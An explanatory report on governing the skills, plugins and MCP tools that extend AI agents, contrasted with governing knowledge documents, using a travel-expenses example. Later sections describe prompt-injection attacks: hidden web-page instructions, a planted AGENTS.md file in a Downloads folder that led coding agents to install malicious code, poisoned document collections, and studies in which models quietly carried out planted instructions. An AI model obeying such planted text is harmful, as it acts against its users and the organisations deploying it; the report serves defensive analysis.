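# Governing and testing the skills, plugins and tools that extend AI agents

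## What documents, skills, plugins and tools are

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in steps, reading material and taking actions through software. Organisations give agents two kinds of material. Documents, such as a travel policy, a product manual or a price list, inform the agent. *Extensions*, an umbrella term for skills, plugins and tools, change what the agent does or can do. Most organisations already have some people who look after documents and others who look after software, but it isn't always clear which group should govern an extension. A skill can be a single page of plain text in the same file format as a travel policy, and a plugin can hold pages of advice alongside a program that starts whenever the agent does.

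### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. If you ask it to arrange a meeting, it lists the steps and "you become its hands" (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*), opening the calendar and sending the email yourself. An agent can act because software around the model, usually called the client or host, runs it in a loop. The client assembles the *context*, which is all the text the model receives at one time, including standing instructions, the user's request, any relevant documents and a list of available actions. The model then writes either an answer or a request for an action, such as opening a file. If it requests an action, the client carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the loop repeats until the model gives an answer or someone stops it.

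The model never acts on a file or a bank account directly. Every action goes through the client, which can refuse it or ask a person first. There is no similar check on the text the model reads. The user's request, a manual and a stranger's email all enter the same context, and an agent may follow an instruction that its user only wanted it to read. This is called prompt injection when it works against the user's interest.

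Context is also limited. Clients measure it in tokens, which are fragments of text that average a little under one English word. Every token of background material leaves less room for the task, and much of the design of skills follows from this limit.

### Knowledge documents

A knowledge document is a text that gives an agent information. Some products load such texts every time. In the Claude apps, made by the AI company Anthropic, a *project* holds background knowledge that is present from the start of each chat, according to Anthropic's *What are skills?*. Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, similarly loads a file of standing notes called CLAUDE.md. In other set-ups, the agent searches a library and opens a document only when the task calls for it. In all these cases, no code runs and the document gives the agent no new permissions.

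In the Claude Code manual, Anthropic advises moving a section of CLAUDE.md into a skill once it has grown from a fact into a procedure. This is a sensible distinction, but it requires judging the content, and no software enforces it. A policy file can contain a procedure, and the manual also allows skills that hold only reference material, such as a style guide.

### Skills

A skill is a folder that contains a file called SKILL.md, which gives instructions for a task. Anthropic, which devised the format, compared writing a skill to preparing an onboarding guide for a new hire. The folder may also hold scripts (small programs), reference documents and assets such as templates. A skill with text but no code is called an *instruction-only skill*.

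A SKILL.md file begins with the frontmatter, a block of labelled fields between two lines of dashes, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires two fields. The `name` can have up to 64 characters, all lower-case letters, digits or hyphens, and must match the folder's name. The `description` can have up to 1,024 characters and should say what the skill does and when to use it. Four more fields are optional: `license`; `compatibility`, for requirements such as internet access; `metadata`, for whatever authors want to record; and `allowed-tools`, which is still experimental. There is no dedicated field for a version number, reviewer or expiry date, although the specification's sample puts a version number under `metadata`. The instructions have no prescribed form, and the reference validator, a program that tests whether a skill is well formed, checks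 only the frontmatter.

Skills load in stages, which the specification calls progressive disclosure. When a session starts, the client puts only each installed skill's metadata (its name and description, about 100 tokens) into the context. When the model or the user activates a skill, the client loads all of SKILL.md, which contains the instructions and should ideally be under 500 lines and 5,000 tokens. Agent Skills reports in its guide for client makers that most clients let the model decide when to activate a skill and do no keyword matching, though a user can also call a skill by name. The agent reads other files in the folder only when the instructions direct it to them.

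Anthropic's *Agent Skills* illustrates this with a skill for PDF files. A user asks for a summary of a PDF. Claude has already seen the skill's description, which matches the request, so it reads SKILL.md. That file mentions a separate guide to filling in forms, which Claude doesn't open because the task involves no form. Claude runs scripts with a command, and only their output enters the context, not their code. This saves tokens, but it gives the model no chance to notice faults in code it hasn't read.

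Where the script runs depends on the product. When developers use skills through Anthropic's programming interface, the code runs in an isolated container without network access. In Claude Code, it has the same network access as any other program on the user's computer. In the Claude apps, network access depends on the user's and administrator's settings. An early version of Microsoft's agent framework could load a skill's text but not run its scripts, so the same folder may only provide instructions in one product but also run code in another.

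In Claude Code, the `allowed-tools` field approves tools in advance, although it can be misread as a limit. During the turn that invokes the skill, the agent can use the listed tools without asking the user, and every other tool stays available under the usual rules. The approval ends when the user sends another message, but the skill's text remains in the context. Anthropic warns that a skill can grant itself broad access in this way. A separate field, `disallowed-tools`, removes tools.

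Claude Code also lets SKILL.md include commands on specially marked lines, which the common standard does not. The client runs each command before the model reads the file and replaces the line with the command's output. It checks the command against the user's permission rules but does not ask the user for approval. An organisation can switch the feature off. Where it is on, a folder containing only SKILL.md can run code, and a reviewer who looks only for script files will mistake it for an instruction-only skill.

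### Tools and MCP servers

A tool is a function that the agent can call and that reads from or acts on another system. The context contains the tool's name, a description and the arguments it takes. To use the tool, the model writes a request with the tool's name and values for its arguments. The tool's code runs outside the model, and only the result comes back.

The usual way to connect tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for messages between agents and other systems. In a sample message from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, the model supplies only the tool's name, `search`, and one argument, `otters`. An MCP server is a program that offers tools and data to agents through this protocol. The first MCP specification already allowed servers to be either local processes or remote services, and the difference matters for permissions. A local server runs on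 the user's computer, normally with the user's own access to files and networks. A remote server runs on its operator's machines and reaches other systems through whatever account the user or an administrator has connected to it. A server can also offer *resources*, which are data to read, and *prompts*, which are ready-made message templates, so it may supply knowledge documents as well as tools.

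The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification states that tools "represent arbitrary code execution" and requires hosts to obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any of them. Clients should also distrust a tool's description of its own behaviour unless it comes from a trusted server. The protocol's documentation on tools calls them "model-controlled", because the model can find and call them automatically, and recommends that a person always be able to deny a call. These requirements and recommendations apply to the people who build clients, but the protocol cannot check that a client asks for consent or that the user reads the request before agreeing.

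### Plugins

A plugin is an installable bundle that may contain skills, tools, MCP servers and hooks. *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* (Kirschner, 2026) gives the example of an assistant for releasing new software. A skill sets out when to release and how to respond if something fails, and an MCP server connects the agent to the release platform. The plugin packages them so that a colleague can install both at once.

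Hooks are commands that the client runs automatically at set moments, and the model does not control whether they run. Anthropic's *Plugins reference* lists about thirty such moments, including when a session starts, when a user submits a prompt and just before a tool call. A hook that runs before a tool call can block it, so organisations can use hooks as a safeguard as well as a convenience.

Installing a plugin can have effects even if nobody uses it. According to Anthropic's Claude Code manual, an enabled plugin is part of every session, and anything it runs has the user's permissions. The names and descriptions of its skills are in the context on every turn, its MCP servers start up, and its hooks run when their events occur.

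Agent Plugins 1.0, a portable format that several companies published in August 2026, covers less ground. It standardises only skills and MCP servers. Kirschner writes that hooks do not yet have a consistent security model across clients, so each client may add its own hooks in a separate directory. Hou, Wang and Blount (2026), in *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more*, list what else the format leaves out, including a permission model, sandboxing requirements and any verification of who made the plugin. They defend the omissions by arguing that a code editor and a managed company platform have different obligations to their users. That is reasonable for a packaging standard, but it means that conforming to the standard is no evidence that a plugin is safe. The specification does require clients to reject package files that lie outside the plugin's own folder, but this does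 not limit what a program from the plugin can reach once it is running.

People find plugins and skills through marketplaces, which are public sites from which anyone can install them. An organisation may instead keep an internal catalogue that lists the extensions it has approved, with their owners and versions.

### A short history

OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023 and withdrew them about a year later. They connected ChatGPT to outside web services, so they were closer to today's tools than to today's bundles. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and introduced skills in October 2025 with *Introducing Agent Skills* (2025). It published the skill format as an open standard on 18 December. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the specification "deliciously tiny" but also heavily under-specified, citing the tool-approval field as an example.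 Adoption was still quick. Agent Skills' *Client Showcase* has listed 33 products that support the format, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot. For MCP, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of the development kits, a fourfold increase within the year, and over 950 servers in Claude's own directory. Downloads are a loose measure of use, since automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly, but the growth is hard to dispute. Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel developed Agent Plugins 1.0, and Google joined them on 6 August 2026. Within a week, GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) announced support on all Copilot plans. Claude Code has its own plugin format.

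### Travel expenses in four stages

Suppose that a company uses an agent to help with travel expenses and builds it up piece by piece.

The example begins with the travel policy, which is a knowledge document. The policy allows up to £180 a night for hotels, requires a receipt for anything over £25, and gives employees 60 days to claim. When someone asks whether the company will cover a £195 room, the agent answers from the text. The new harm is a wrong answer. If the policy is out of date, the agent repeats the old limit to everyone who asks, and employees book rooms based on it. A clerk still checks every claim and can catch the mistake. Someone with access to the file could also plant an instruction in it, but the agent can't yet do anything except reply.

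Next the finance team writes a skill for checking a claim. It contains no code:

```
---
name: check-expense-claim
description: Checks a travel expense claim against company policy.
  Use when an employee submits a claim or asks whether a cost qualifies.
---
1. Open the current travel policy.
2. Compare each item with the limit for its category.
3. Mark items over the limit and draft a reply to the employee.
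4. Refer any claim above £1,000 to a manager.
```

With a skill, the agent can do the wrong thing as well as say it. A mistake in step 2 affects every claim that the agent checks. If the skill's description is too broad, the skill also loads for supplier invoices, and if it is too narrow, the skill never loads and the agent improvises. Part or all of a correct skill can also be lost during a long session. When Claude Code summarises a conversation to free up context, it keeps only the first 5,000 tokens of each skill and may drop older skills altogether, so the rule about managers could be lost if it came at the end of a much longer file. Agent Skills warns client makers that such a loss degrades the agent's work "without any visible error". A skill's instructions also affect how the agent uses the tools it already has. If it can send email, one added sentence could make it copy every claim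 to an outside address.

The team then adds a script that reads photographed receipts and returns the date, currency and total. Like any software, the script can have bugs. It might return 1.25 for a German receipt of 1.250,00 euros, and the model is unlikely to catch the error because it sees the output but not the code. Unless something confines it, a script running on an employee's laptop can also open any file the employee can open and send it elsewhere. In a container without network access, the script could still misread a receipt but could not send anything out. Because receipts come from hotels and taxi firms, the script may also bring text written by strangers into the agent's context.

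Finally, the company adds a tool that pays the claim. It sets up an MCP server in front of its payment system, with a function that takes a claim number, an amount and a bank account. Every earlier fault can now cost the company money. The outdated limit can lead to an overpayment, and a sentence planted in a receipt can cause the agent to make a payment it shouldn't. The tool also creates new risks. If the server is slow to respond and the agent tries again, the company may pay twice. Because the server uses the finance department's credentials, an employee who has no authority to make a payment may be able to cause one by asking the agent. Claude Code should ask for consent before paying, but if the skill lists the payment tool under `allowed-tools`, it makes the payment in that turn without asking anyone, unless the company has set it to ignore such approvals.

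## The case for governing documents as content and extensions as software

In the expenses example, the travel policy could misinform an employee, while the payment tool could send money to the wrong account. Because of this difference, one view of governance is that an organisation should manage documents like any other published content and extensions like any other software, with different people, tests and approvals for each.

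### Why the two need different treatment

A document that is wrong, out of date or seen by the wrong person does harm through its reader. If the agent quotes the wrong limit for hotel spending, the clerk can still catch the mistake. An extension acts with somebody's authority, so it can do harm without a reader in between. For example, it can pay a claim twice before anyone checks the payment.

People also find faults in documents and software in different ways. A finance manager can find an error in the travel policy by reading it. Reading the receipt script is much less useful, because its mistake with German amounts appears only when someone runs it. A security engineer can establish that the script contacts no outside address, but does not know whether the hotel limit should be £180 or £200.

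Using one process for everything would cause problems whichever process the organisation chose. If every change to a price list had to wait for a security review, the agent would quote old prices in the meantime. If a script needed only the same approval as a policy page, managers would approve code based on its description.

On this view, whether something counts as software depends on its effect on the agent, not its file format. A skill that contains only instructions counts as software, even though it is a page of prose, because its author wrote it to change what the agent does.

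Some large adopters already work roughly this way. In *How Microsoft Does IT*, a talk on the company's own practice, Johnson (2026) places agents that only retrieve information at the lower end of a risk scale and agents that carry out tasks at the higher end. Microsoft puts its more far-reaching agents through the same kind of approval as professionally developed apps. *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating company agents, treats governed knowledge and agent testing as separate layers. The tests include how an agent behaves when sources conflict, systems fail or its authority changes. None of these adopters or authors has measured whether separate processes work better than a single one, so the case rests mainly on the reasoning above.

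### What document governance involves

For the travel policy, a complete record might look like this:

```
Title:           Travel and expenses policy
Version:         7 (replaces version 6)
Owner:           Head of travel (deputy: payroll manager)
Approval:        Finance director, 12 March 2026
Original:        Finance site, Policies folder
Applies:         1 April 2026 to 31 March 2027
Next review:     1 February 2027
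Classification:  General
Readers:         All employees
AI use:          Answering questions, checking claims
```

The owner is the person who answers for the content. The UK's Government Digital Service requires departments to name an owner for every data asset they identify, and to review the asset's catalogue entry each year. The UK government's *Guidelines and best practices for making government datasets ready for AI* (2026) adds a named person who approves AI uses of the data. This approval is separate from the decision to publish, because a text that suits experienced lawyers may be a poor basis for automatic answers to the public. The interviews behind the guidelines showed that data owners often lack the authority to enforce standards, and naming an owner achieves little if that person can't get a bad document taken down.

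The record should also identify the original document, since an agent may otherwise find a copy in a project folder. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) proposes a document store in which agents can read only published versions and someone other than the author approves each text. Sulpovar works for PromptOwl, which has an interest in such systems, but the rule is familiar from ordinary publishing.

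A review date reminds the owner to reread a document, while an end date marks when it stops applying. According to Johnson, Microsoft sets a six-month expiry on shared workspaces and asks their owners to confirm that they still need them. Its policy is for each workspace to have two owners, so that somebody remains responsible when one leaves. Microsoft also advises administrators of SharePoint, its system for shared documents, to find sites that nobody has opened for a long time and ask the owners whether to keep them. These controls suit an organisation with thousands of sites, but they apply to whole sites rather than to individual documents. An outdated policy on a busy site will therefore remain in place, and may do more damage than one that nobody opens.

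A document's classification label sets how widely people and software may share it. Microsoft uses four main business labels, from "public" to "highly confidential". Each file takes a default label from its workspace. Johnson expects this default to be right in about 99% of cases, and automated checks look for files where it is wrong. In a guide to its internal practice, Microsoft (2026) warns against labels such as "business-critical", because every employee feels that their own work is critical.

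Access rights need more care once an agent does the searching. The system should apply the rights of the person asking, not those of the account that built the search index. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, shows users only files they already have permission to open, and the text it generates takes on the sensitivity labels of the files it used. Other systems may split a document into passages and store them separately, which can lose the label. Under the UK guidelines, teams should therefore check that rights and sensitivity markings stay with extracted text and that they can trace each passage to its source file.

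Version history lets a company explain an agent's decision later. Sulpovar and colleagues imagine an agent that approves a supplier using a risk threshold the company had already replaced. Six months later, an auditor questions the approval, but nobody can tell which version the agent read. Their proposed store logs the version each time an agent opens a document, so the company could also find every other decision that relied on the old threshold.

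When a document stops applying, its owner has to withdraw it from everywhere the agent looks, including the search index and any copies. The organisation may also have a duty to keep records. The UK government, for example, tells its own organisations both to remove obsolete material and to record why they kept or disposed of information. Archiving can satisfy both needs. Once an administrator moves a SharePoint site to Microsoft's archive, Copilot no longer draws on it, but the organisation can still find it through its compliance and administrator searches.

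### When an old document overrides a correct answer

Retrieval systems commonly convert each passage into a set of numbers that represents its meaning, then select the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Two versions of a travel policy that differ only in the hotel limit will get almost the same numbers. *HoH* (2025), a benchmark of how outdated information affects AI answers, reports that even retrieval methods that took time into account returned outdated text more than half the time. Outdated passages also damaged the answers far more than irrelevant ones did. Queensland Government's *Artificial Intelligence and public records* warns that an assistant may also choose an old draft because somebody opened it recently.

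Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) give the clearest measurement of how often outdated documents overturn a model's correct answers in *Stale-Document Poisoning*. They collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official sources had reversed their position, and prepared matching documents for the old and new answers. They counted a failure only if a model answered correctly with no document and then wrongly after receiving the old one. Without any instruction to trust it, a single outdated document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the prompt told the models to follow the document over their prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%.

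Those rates come from only about fifty questions per model, and both model families date from 2024. But greater knowledge did not protect the newer GPT-5.5, which abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers after receiving an outdated document. A company's travel policy is probably an even harder case, because the model never learned the company's hotel limit and so has no correct answer to compare with the old page. Employers also generally do tell agents to follow company policy.

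Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether dates help. In 50 further comparisons, they kept the old document the same and changed only the date on which the model had to answer. The dates alone made little difference. When the prompt stated when the old advice stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. An "applies until" line is therefore more useful than a publication date, provided that the model receives it and someone keeps it accurate. Favouring recent documents in search reduced the failures by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were right, but wrong dates could push the system towards the old text.

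Sulpovar and colleagues tested the effect of governing the collection itself. When old versions of documents were present, answers from their store passed a quality check 97% of the time, compared with 90% to 93% for ordinary keyword search. The test had only 30 questions, so the gap is one or two answers. The result suggests that withdrawing old versions helps, but the test was too small to show how much.

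### When an agent finds what nobody meant to share

Before AI assistants, a salary spreadsheet on an open site might go unread for years because nobody knew it was there. But an assistant searches everything its user has permission to open. *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, guidance that NHS England stopped updating in March 2026, notes that Copilot may surface material that a person can open but should never have been able to. When this happens, the assistant has followed the access rights correctly, but those rights were set too broadly.

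Most of the figures on over-sharing come from companies that sell remedies for it. The data security firm Concentric AI, in its *Data Risk Report 2H 2025*, found sensitive information in close to 60% of the records that organisations in its sample shared with all staff. This figure doesn't measure how many of those records reached someone who shouldn't have seen them. ShareGate, which sells tools for managing Microsoft 365, surveyed more than 850 IT and security leaders. Lagonsin (2026), in *ShareGate survey says AI exposed data at 29% of firms*, reports that 29% of organisations had experienced an AI-driven data exposure. Although 93% of respondents were confident in their governance, only 51% had completed an organisation-wide review after switching the AI tools on. The exposure rate depends on what each respondent counted as an incident, so it is weaker evidence than the gap between confidence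 and completed reviews.

The lasting remedy is for site owners to review who has access and remove any access that isn't needed. That takes time, so Microsoft offers two stopgaps. An administrator can restrict a site to a named group, which limits Copilot in the same way, or can leave permissions alone and hide the site from Copilot and company-wide search. Hiding is the weaker option because, according to Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content*, a hidden site can still appear for a user who has recently interacted with it.

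### How to test a document collection

The owner of the travel policy can test it without writing code. The main tool is a list of questions, each with the correct answer, the passage that supports it and the people who may receive it. One question might be whether the company will cover a £195 room. The correct answer is no, because the limit is £180, and the supporting passage is the hotel section of version 7.

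Testers should record the passage the agent found as well as its answer, because the remedy depends on which was wrong. If the agent found the wrong passage, someone needs to fix the search index or remove a competing document. If it found the right passage but still gave the wrong answer, the wording may be unclear or the model may be unsuitable. A correct answer from the wrong passage is also a failure, since it may have been luck. The test questions should include a few that the policy doesn't cover, to check whether the agent invents a rule.

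Testers can check for superseded text by asking about something that changed between versions and inspecting everything the search returned, even if the final answer was right. Ahmed and colleagues found that models sometimes recognised a document as outdated or uncertain and followed it anyway, so an old passage in the results is a fault that could affect later answers. Testers can check access by asking the same question from an account that shouldn't have access to the answer.

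Some systems need to be tested more than once, because a test that passes may later fail even if no document has changed. Sulpovar and colleagues ran 50 queries repeatedly over a collection of 1,060 documents. With a common kind of meaning-based search, 80% of the queries returned a different set of documents when repeated, while keyword search returned the same set every time.

Someone should rerun the list whenever a document, the index or the model changes. Between runs, *AGL-1* (2026), a proposed design for governing AI in companies, recommends checking for conflicting and superseded documents and monitoring the index's age and how much of the collection it covers. Methods for judging the answers seem less mature than those for managing the sources. Government Digital Service's *Data maturity* (2026), written after a joint project with The National Archives on legislation and case law,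 described the legal data as already close to ready for AI and called evaluating AI outputs the biggest opportunity for government in the next phase.

### Documents and extensions side by side

The extension column below draws on *Skills for enterprise*, where Anthropic tells administrators to have someone other than the author review each skill, require test cases before approval, and keep the previous version ready in case the new one fails.

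| | Knowledge document | Extension |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Gives the agent facts, rules or decisions | Changes what the agent does or can do |
| Typical failure | Wrong or outdated content, or the wrong reader | Wrong action, action at the wrong time, or too much access |
| Test | Questions with known answers, sources and permitted readers | Trial runs of the extension alone and alongside others, plus security checks |
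| Owner | The person responsible for the subject | The team that maintains the extension |
| Approval | A subject expert confirms the content and audience | An independent reviewer confirms the behaviour, access and security |
| Response when it fails | Correct or withdraw the text, update the index, trace decisions that relied on it | Disable it, restore the last good version, cancel its credentials, reverse its actions where possible |

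The last row matters most in an emergency. Correcting the travel policy is enough to make the next answer right, although people may already have relied on the old policy. Disabling the payment tool stops further payments but doesn't recover money already sent.

### Sound skills and ungoverned data

A company could do everything in the extension column well and still get bad results. Winks's *Enterprise Skills* gives the example of a skill that reports a quarterly figure. The skill can pass every security check and run exactly as written, yet produce the wrong number because two of the company's systems define the figure differently. The skill governs only the procedure, so the quality of its output is limited by the quality of the data it uses.

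The expense-checking skill has the same weakness, because its first step is to open the current travel policy. If the library holds two policies and the agent opens the older one, the agent will follow every instruction correctly and reject valid claims. A security reviewer would find nothing wrong with the skill. An evaluation suite would probably miss the problem too, because its author would have supplied the right policy for the test, and the library can change after the skill has passed.

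Winks would add a requirement to Anthropic's process that any skill that reads business data draw on a governed source before it is released. Winks works for Atlan, which sells a catalogue of such sources, and gives no data on how often the problem occurs. The reasoning is sound without that data, and the results on stale documents show that models do follow bad sources. But Winks overstates the case by claiming that a governed layer "guarantees what's true". Even if a catalogue specifies which definition of revenue the company uses, the revenue figure will be wrong if a clerk entered the wrong amount.

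A smaller step would help in many cases. Anthropic advises companies to record each skill's dependencies (MCP servers, software packages and outside services). If the record also listed the documents and datasets that the skill reads, the owner of the travel policy would know whom to tell about a new version, and the skill's owner would know when to rerun the tests. Separate governance still makes sense, but each group needs to know what the other has changed.

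### The assumption that reading and acting stay apart

This view depends on being able to separate what an agent reads from what it does. The separation is clearest for an agent that only finds documents and replies. Once the same agent can pay claims, there is no longer a reader who might catch an outdated limit. Sulpovar and colleagues leave the authorisation of actions outside their system, but they acknowledge that whether an action is appropriate depends partly on the knowledge behind it.

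The categories are also hard to keep apart in their own store, which holds glossaries and reference texts alongside prompts, personas and tool descriptions, all in the same plain-text format. A subject expert can confirm that any of these is accurate, current and accessible to the right people without looking for sentences that the agent might obey as instructions.

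## The case that text read by an agent is never only content

The opposing view is that a subject expert's approval is never enough to make a document safe. A language model receives instructions and information as one stream of text, so any document that reaches an agent can change what the agent does. If so, a company that runs security checks on its plugins but checks its policy documents only for accuracy has no security check on most of the text that could steer its agents.

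### Why a model can't separate instructions from data

When the client adds the travel policy to the context, it may label the policy as a document, but the label is also text, and the model computes its answer from the whole sequence. Training makes the model tend to follow the employee rather than the document, but nothing in the model enforces this.

Early work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that it could be anyone whose text the model might later retrieve. They hid instructions from human visitors in the text of a web page, and these affected Microsoft's Bing Chat when it read the page. They called this *indirect prompt injection* and compared reading untrusted text to running untrusted code. They also pointed out that an attacker could do harm even if the model had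 no tools, by making it summarise a document wrongly or leave out a source.

Programmers once had a similar problem with databases. A website may build a command in SQL, the usual language for querying databases, by inserting whatever a visitor types. In an SQL injection attack, the visitor types text that the database runs as part of the command, which can expose or alter everything in the database. The fix is a *parameterised query*, in which the website sends the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

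David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in December 2025 that language models may never have an equivalent of the fix for SQL injection. As *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* explains, a database handles commands and data differently, whereas a model only predicts the next token. If a recruiter asks a model to score a CV, and the candidate has hidden a line in it telling the model to approve the application, the request and the hidden line reach the model in the same way.

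Developers can make such attacks harder by marking outside text as data or by training models to prioritize instructions. In David C's view, these methods reduce the risk but don't create a boundary. Filters that block known phrases are weaker still, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. The article compares the model to a *confused deputy*, a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who has none. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so they can only make attacks less likely and limit the damage.

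Even a model that recognised every instruction in a document would still have to work out which ones it should follow. The finance team wants the agent to apply the policy's rule that meals over £25 need a receipt. A planted line saying that one hotel needs no receipts has the same form. To tell them apart, the agent would have to know who wrote each line and whether that person had the authority to set the rule.

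In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) saw this confusion in tests of 19 models. They gave the models programming and file-management tasks, and planted instructions in project files, settings and terminal output. GPT-5 often treated the planted instructions as ordinary preparation for the task and carried them out alongside the real work. The attacks succeeded in 26.3% of its runs, but it completed the user's task in 94.3% of all the runs under attack, so a user who looked only at the finished work might not notice an attack.

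### How often attacks succeed

Measured attack success rates range from below 1% to nearly 100%, partly because researchers count different things. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), Dziemian, Lin and colleagues counted single attempts in a public competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

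Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly what action they had to make it take. Real attackers usually know less, so the paper treats its success rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. But a real attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of succeeding, about 140 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success.

Newer models resist human attackers much better. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark, and in July that Claude Opus 5's largest agent-safety gain was in resistance to prompt injection. Two secondary accounts of the company's tests give figures. According to the agency Digital Applied (2026), attacks that adapted to the model's responses succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 in coding tasks, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8. *Prompt Injection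 Robustness* reports a much larger improvement for agents that use a web browser. Without added safeguards, the success rate fell from 80.41% for Opus 4.6 to 0.68% for Mythos Preview. Safeguards outside the model cut the Opus 4.6 rate to 7.43%. Anthropic was testing its own products, though the Opus 4.6 result without safeguards reflects poorly on the company.

Automated attackers still succeed. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind set groups of AI agents to attack seven models in 100 scenarios, with up to 320 attempts at each. They counted results by scenario rather than by attempt. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model, resisted the attacks in 66% of the scenarios. Three models with downloadable weights, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each did so in 1%.

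These rates are probably higher than a company would see in normal use. The tests ran the Gemini models without their usual defences and gave the attackers harmless goals, such as logging an unrelated health reading. A model that fell for one of these might still refuse to send out a password. But the results got worse as the attacker improved. Over the first 150 attempts, Gemini 4 Argon resisted weaker Gemini models in every scenario, but resisted another copy of itself in only 87% of them. A good score against this year's attackers may therefore not last. A company that uses one of the weaker open models should expect a determined attacker to succeed.

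### The instruction file in the Downloads folder

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes an attack on a customer's computer. A coding agent was about to install a malicious package of outside code when the firm's software detected and blocked it. The agent was following a file called AGENTS.md in the user's Downloads folder. Developers use files with this name to instruct coding agents, and this one looked like ordinary engineering notes. Nobody knew how it had got there.

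The firm then tried the file on OpenAI's Codex, which ran the attacker's code in more than 90% of attempts (Markovic, 2026, *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*). Most of these tests used a harmless stand-in for the malicious package. Claude Code was harder to fool, but a different attack, aimed at the user's login token, worked about half the time.

Two safeguards failed. Operating systems ask for the user's approval before running a downloaded program, but they don't do this for text files. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, but Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there, and websites can save files to it without the user's approval.

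Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents, as KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) points out, so it has a commercial interest in the threat. It also argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that obeys AGENTS.md is working as intended. That is a fair description of how the file works, but a less convincing reason to obey one found in the Downloads folder. A vendor could refuse to trust instruction files there, whatever the user has done in that folder before.

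The firm's slogan that "Markdown is the new executable" also goes too far. Markdown is the plain-text format of AGENTS.md and SKILL.md, but also of many ordinary documents. Codex loaded this file because of its name and location. Under another name, the same text would have had no effect unless the agent opened it during a task, and even then the model might have treated it as material to read rather than as instructions. The case is strong evidence that companies should control instruction files as strictly as programs, but weaker evidence that they should do the same for a policy that an agent consults for a fact.

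### Files that fall between the categories

Much of what developers put in AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md is information, such as where a project keeps its tests, but the agent loads the whole file as instructions. NVIDIA recommends protecting AGENTS.md with security software and watching for unexpected changes to it, as a company might for a program.

Text from ordinary documents can also end up in such a file. An audit on skills.sh, a public site for skills, covers a skill that tells the agent to copy technical content and conventions from a project's README, its introductory document, into AGENTS.md. The README's author may be a stranger. The audit rated the skill a critical risk, partly because nobody checks the text before the agent adopts it. After copying the text, the agent will also load it as instructions in later sessions.

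A tool's description is in the agent's context even when nobody uses the tool, so an instruction hidden in what looks like documentation could influence how the agent uses its other tools. When a tool runs on a remote server, the server's operator writes the description and may be able to change it after a company has approved the tool.

The reference files inside a skill are easy to overlook. By the time an agent opens one, it is already following the skill's procedure and is likely to treat the file as the next part of that procedure. A review of the skill therefore has to cover these files as well as SKILL.md, even when one of them is a forty-page appendix.

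Some text files can cause code to run without a model's involvement. Google Cloud describes a settings file, distributed in a folder labelled as a coding challenge, that could run outside code after a developer opened the folder in an editor. Security products failed to detect it for several days, and an analyst later confirmed it was malicious. A company that decided what to inspect by file type could easily have let it through as configuration.

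### Poisoned document collections

An attacker can also reach an agent through the document collection it searches. Greshake and colleagues noted in 2023 that this risk applied to an organisation's own files as well as to the web. The attacker has to get one document into the collection, and the search system has to retrieve it in response to someone's question. Many collections take in supplier manuals, customer emails and support tickets automatically, so an outsider may be able to add a document without breaking into the organisation's systems.

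A planted document can mislead an agent with a false statement, even if it contains no instruction. Outdated documents overturned correct answers in Ahmed and colleagues' tests, and a forger could presumably do the same on purpose. A check for hidden instructions would miss a forged page that only gives the wrong bank details for a supplier.

Requiring a subject expert to approve every document before it is added is a better defence against forged facts. The expert should review both the formatted page and the text that the agent will receive, because the two can differ, as the Bing Chat experiment showed. The company can keep outside material in a separate collection so that the agent doesn't retrieve a customer's email as if it were policy.

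Genuine documents can cause similar trouble when they go out of date. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported on llms.txt files, which direct AI agents to a website's documentation. Researchers found unclaimed references in these files across 120 domains. If a criminal claimed one, an agent could install malicious code because a genuine document pointed to it. The usual document controls, such as an owner and a review date, are also security controls here.

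### The reply that effect matters, not file type

Supporters of separate governance can accept all of this evidence and still defend the distinction. A planted sentence can lead an agent to install a package or pay a claim only if somebody has already given the agent the power to do so. According to David C, the worst result of prompt injection is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. In the first stage of the expenses example, the worst result is a bad answer.

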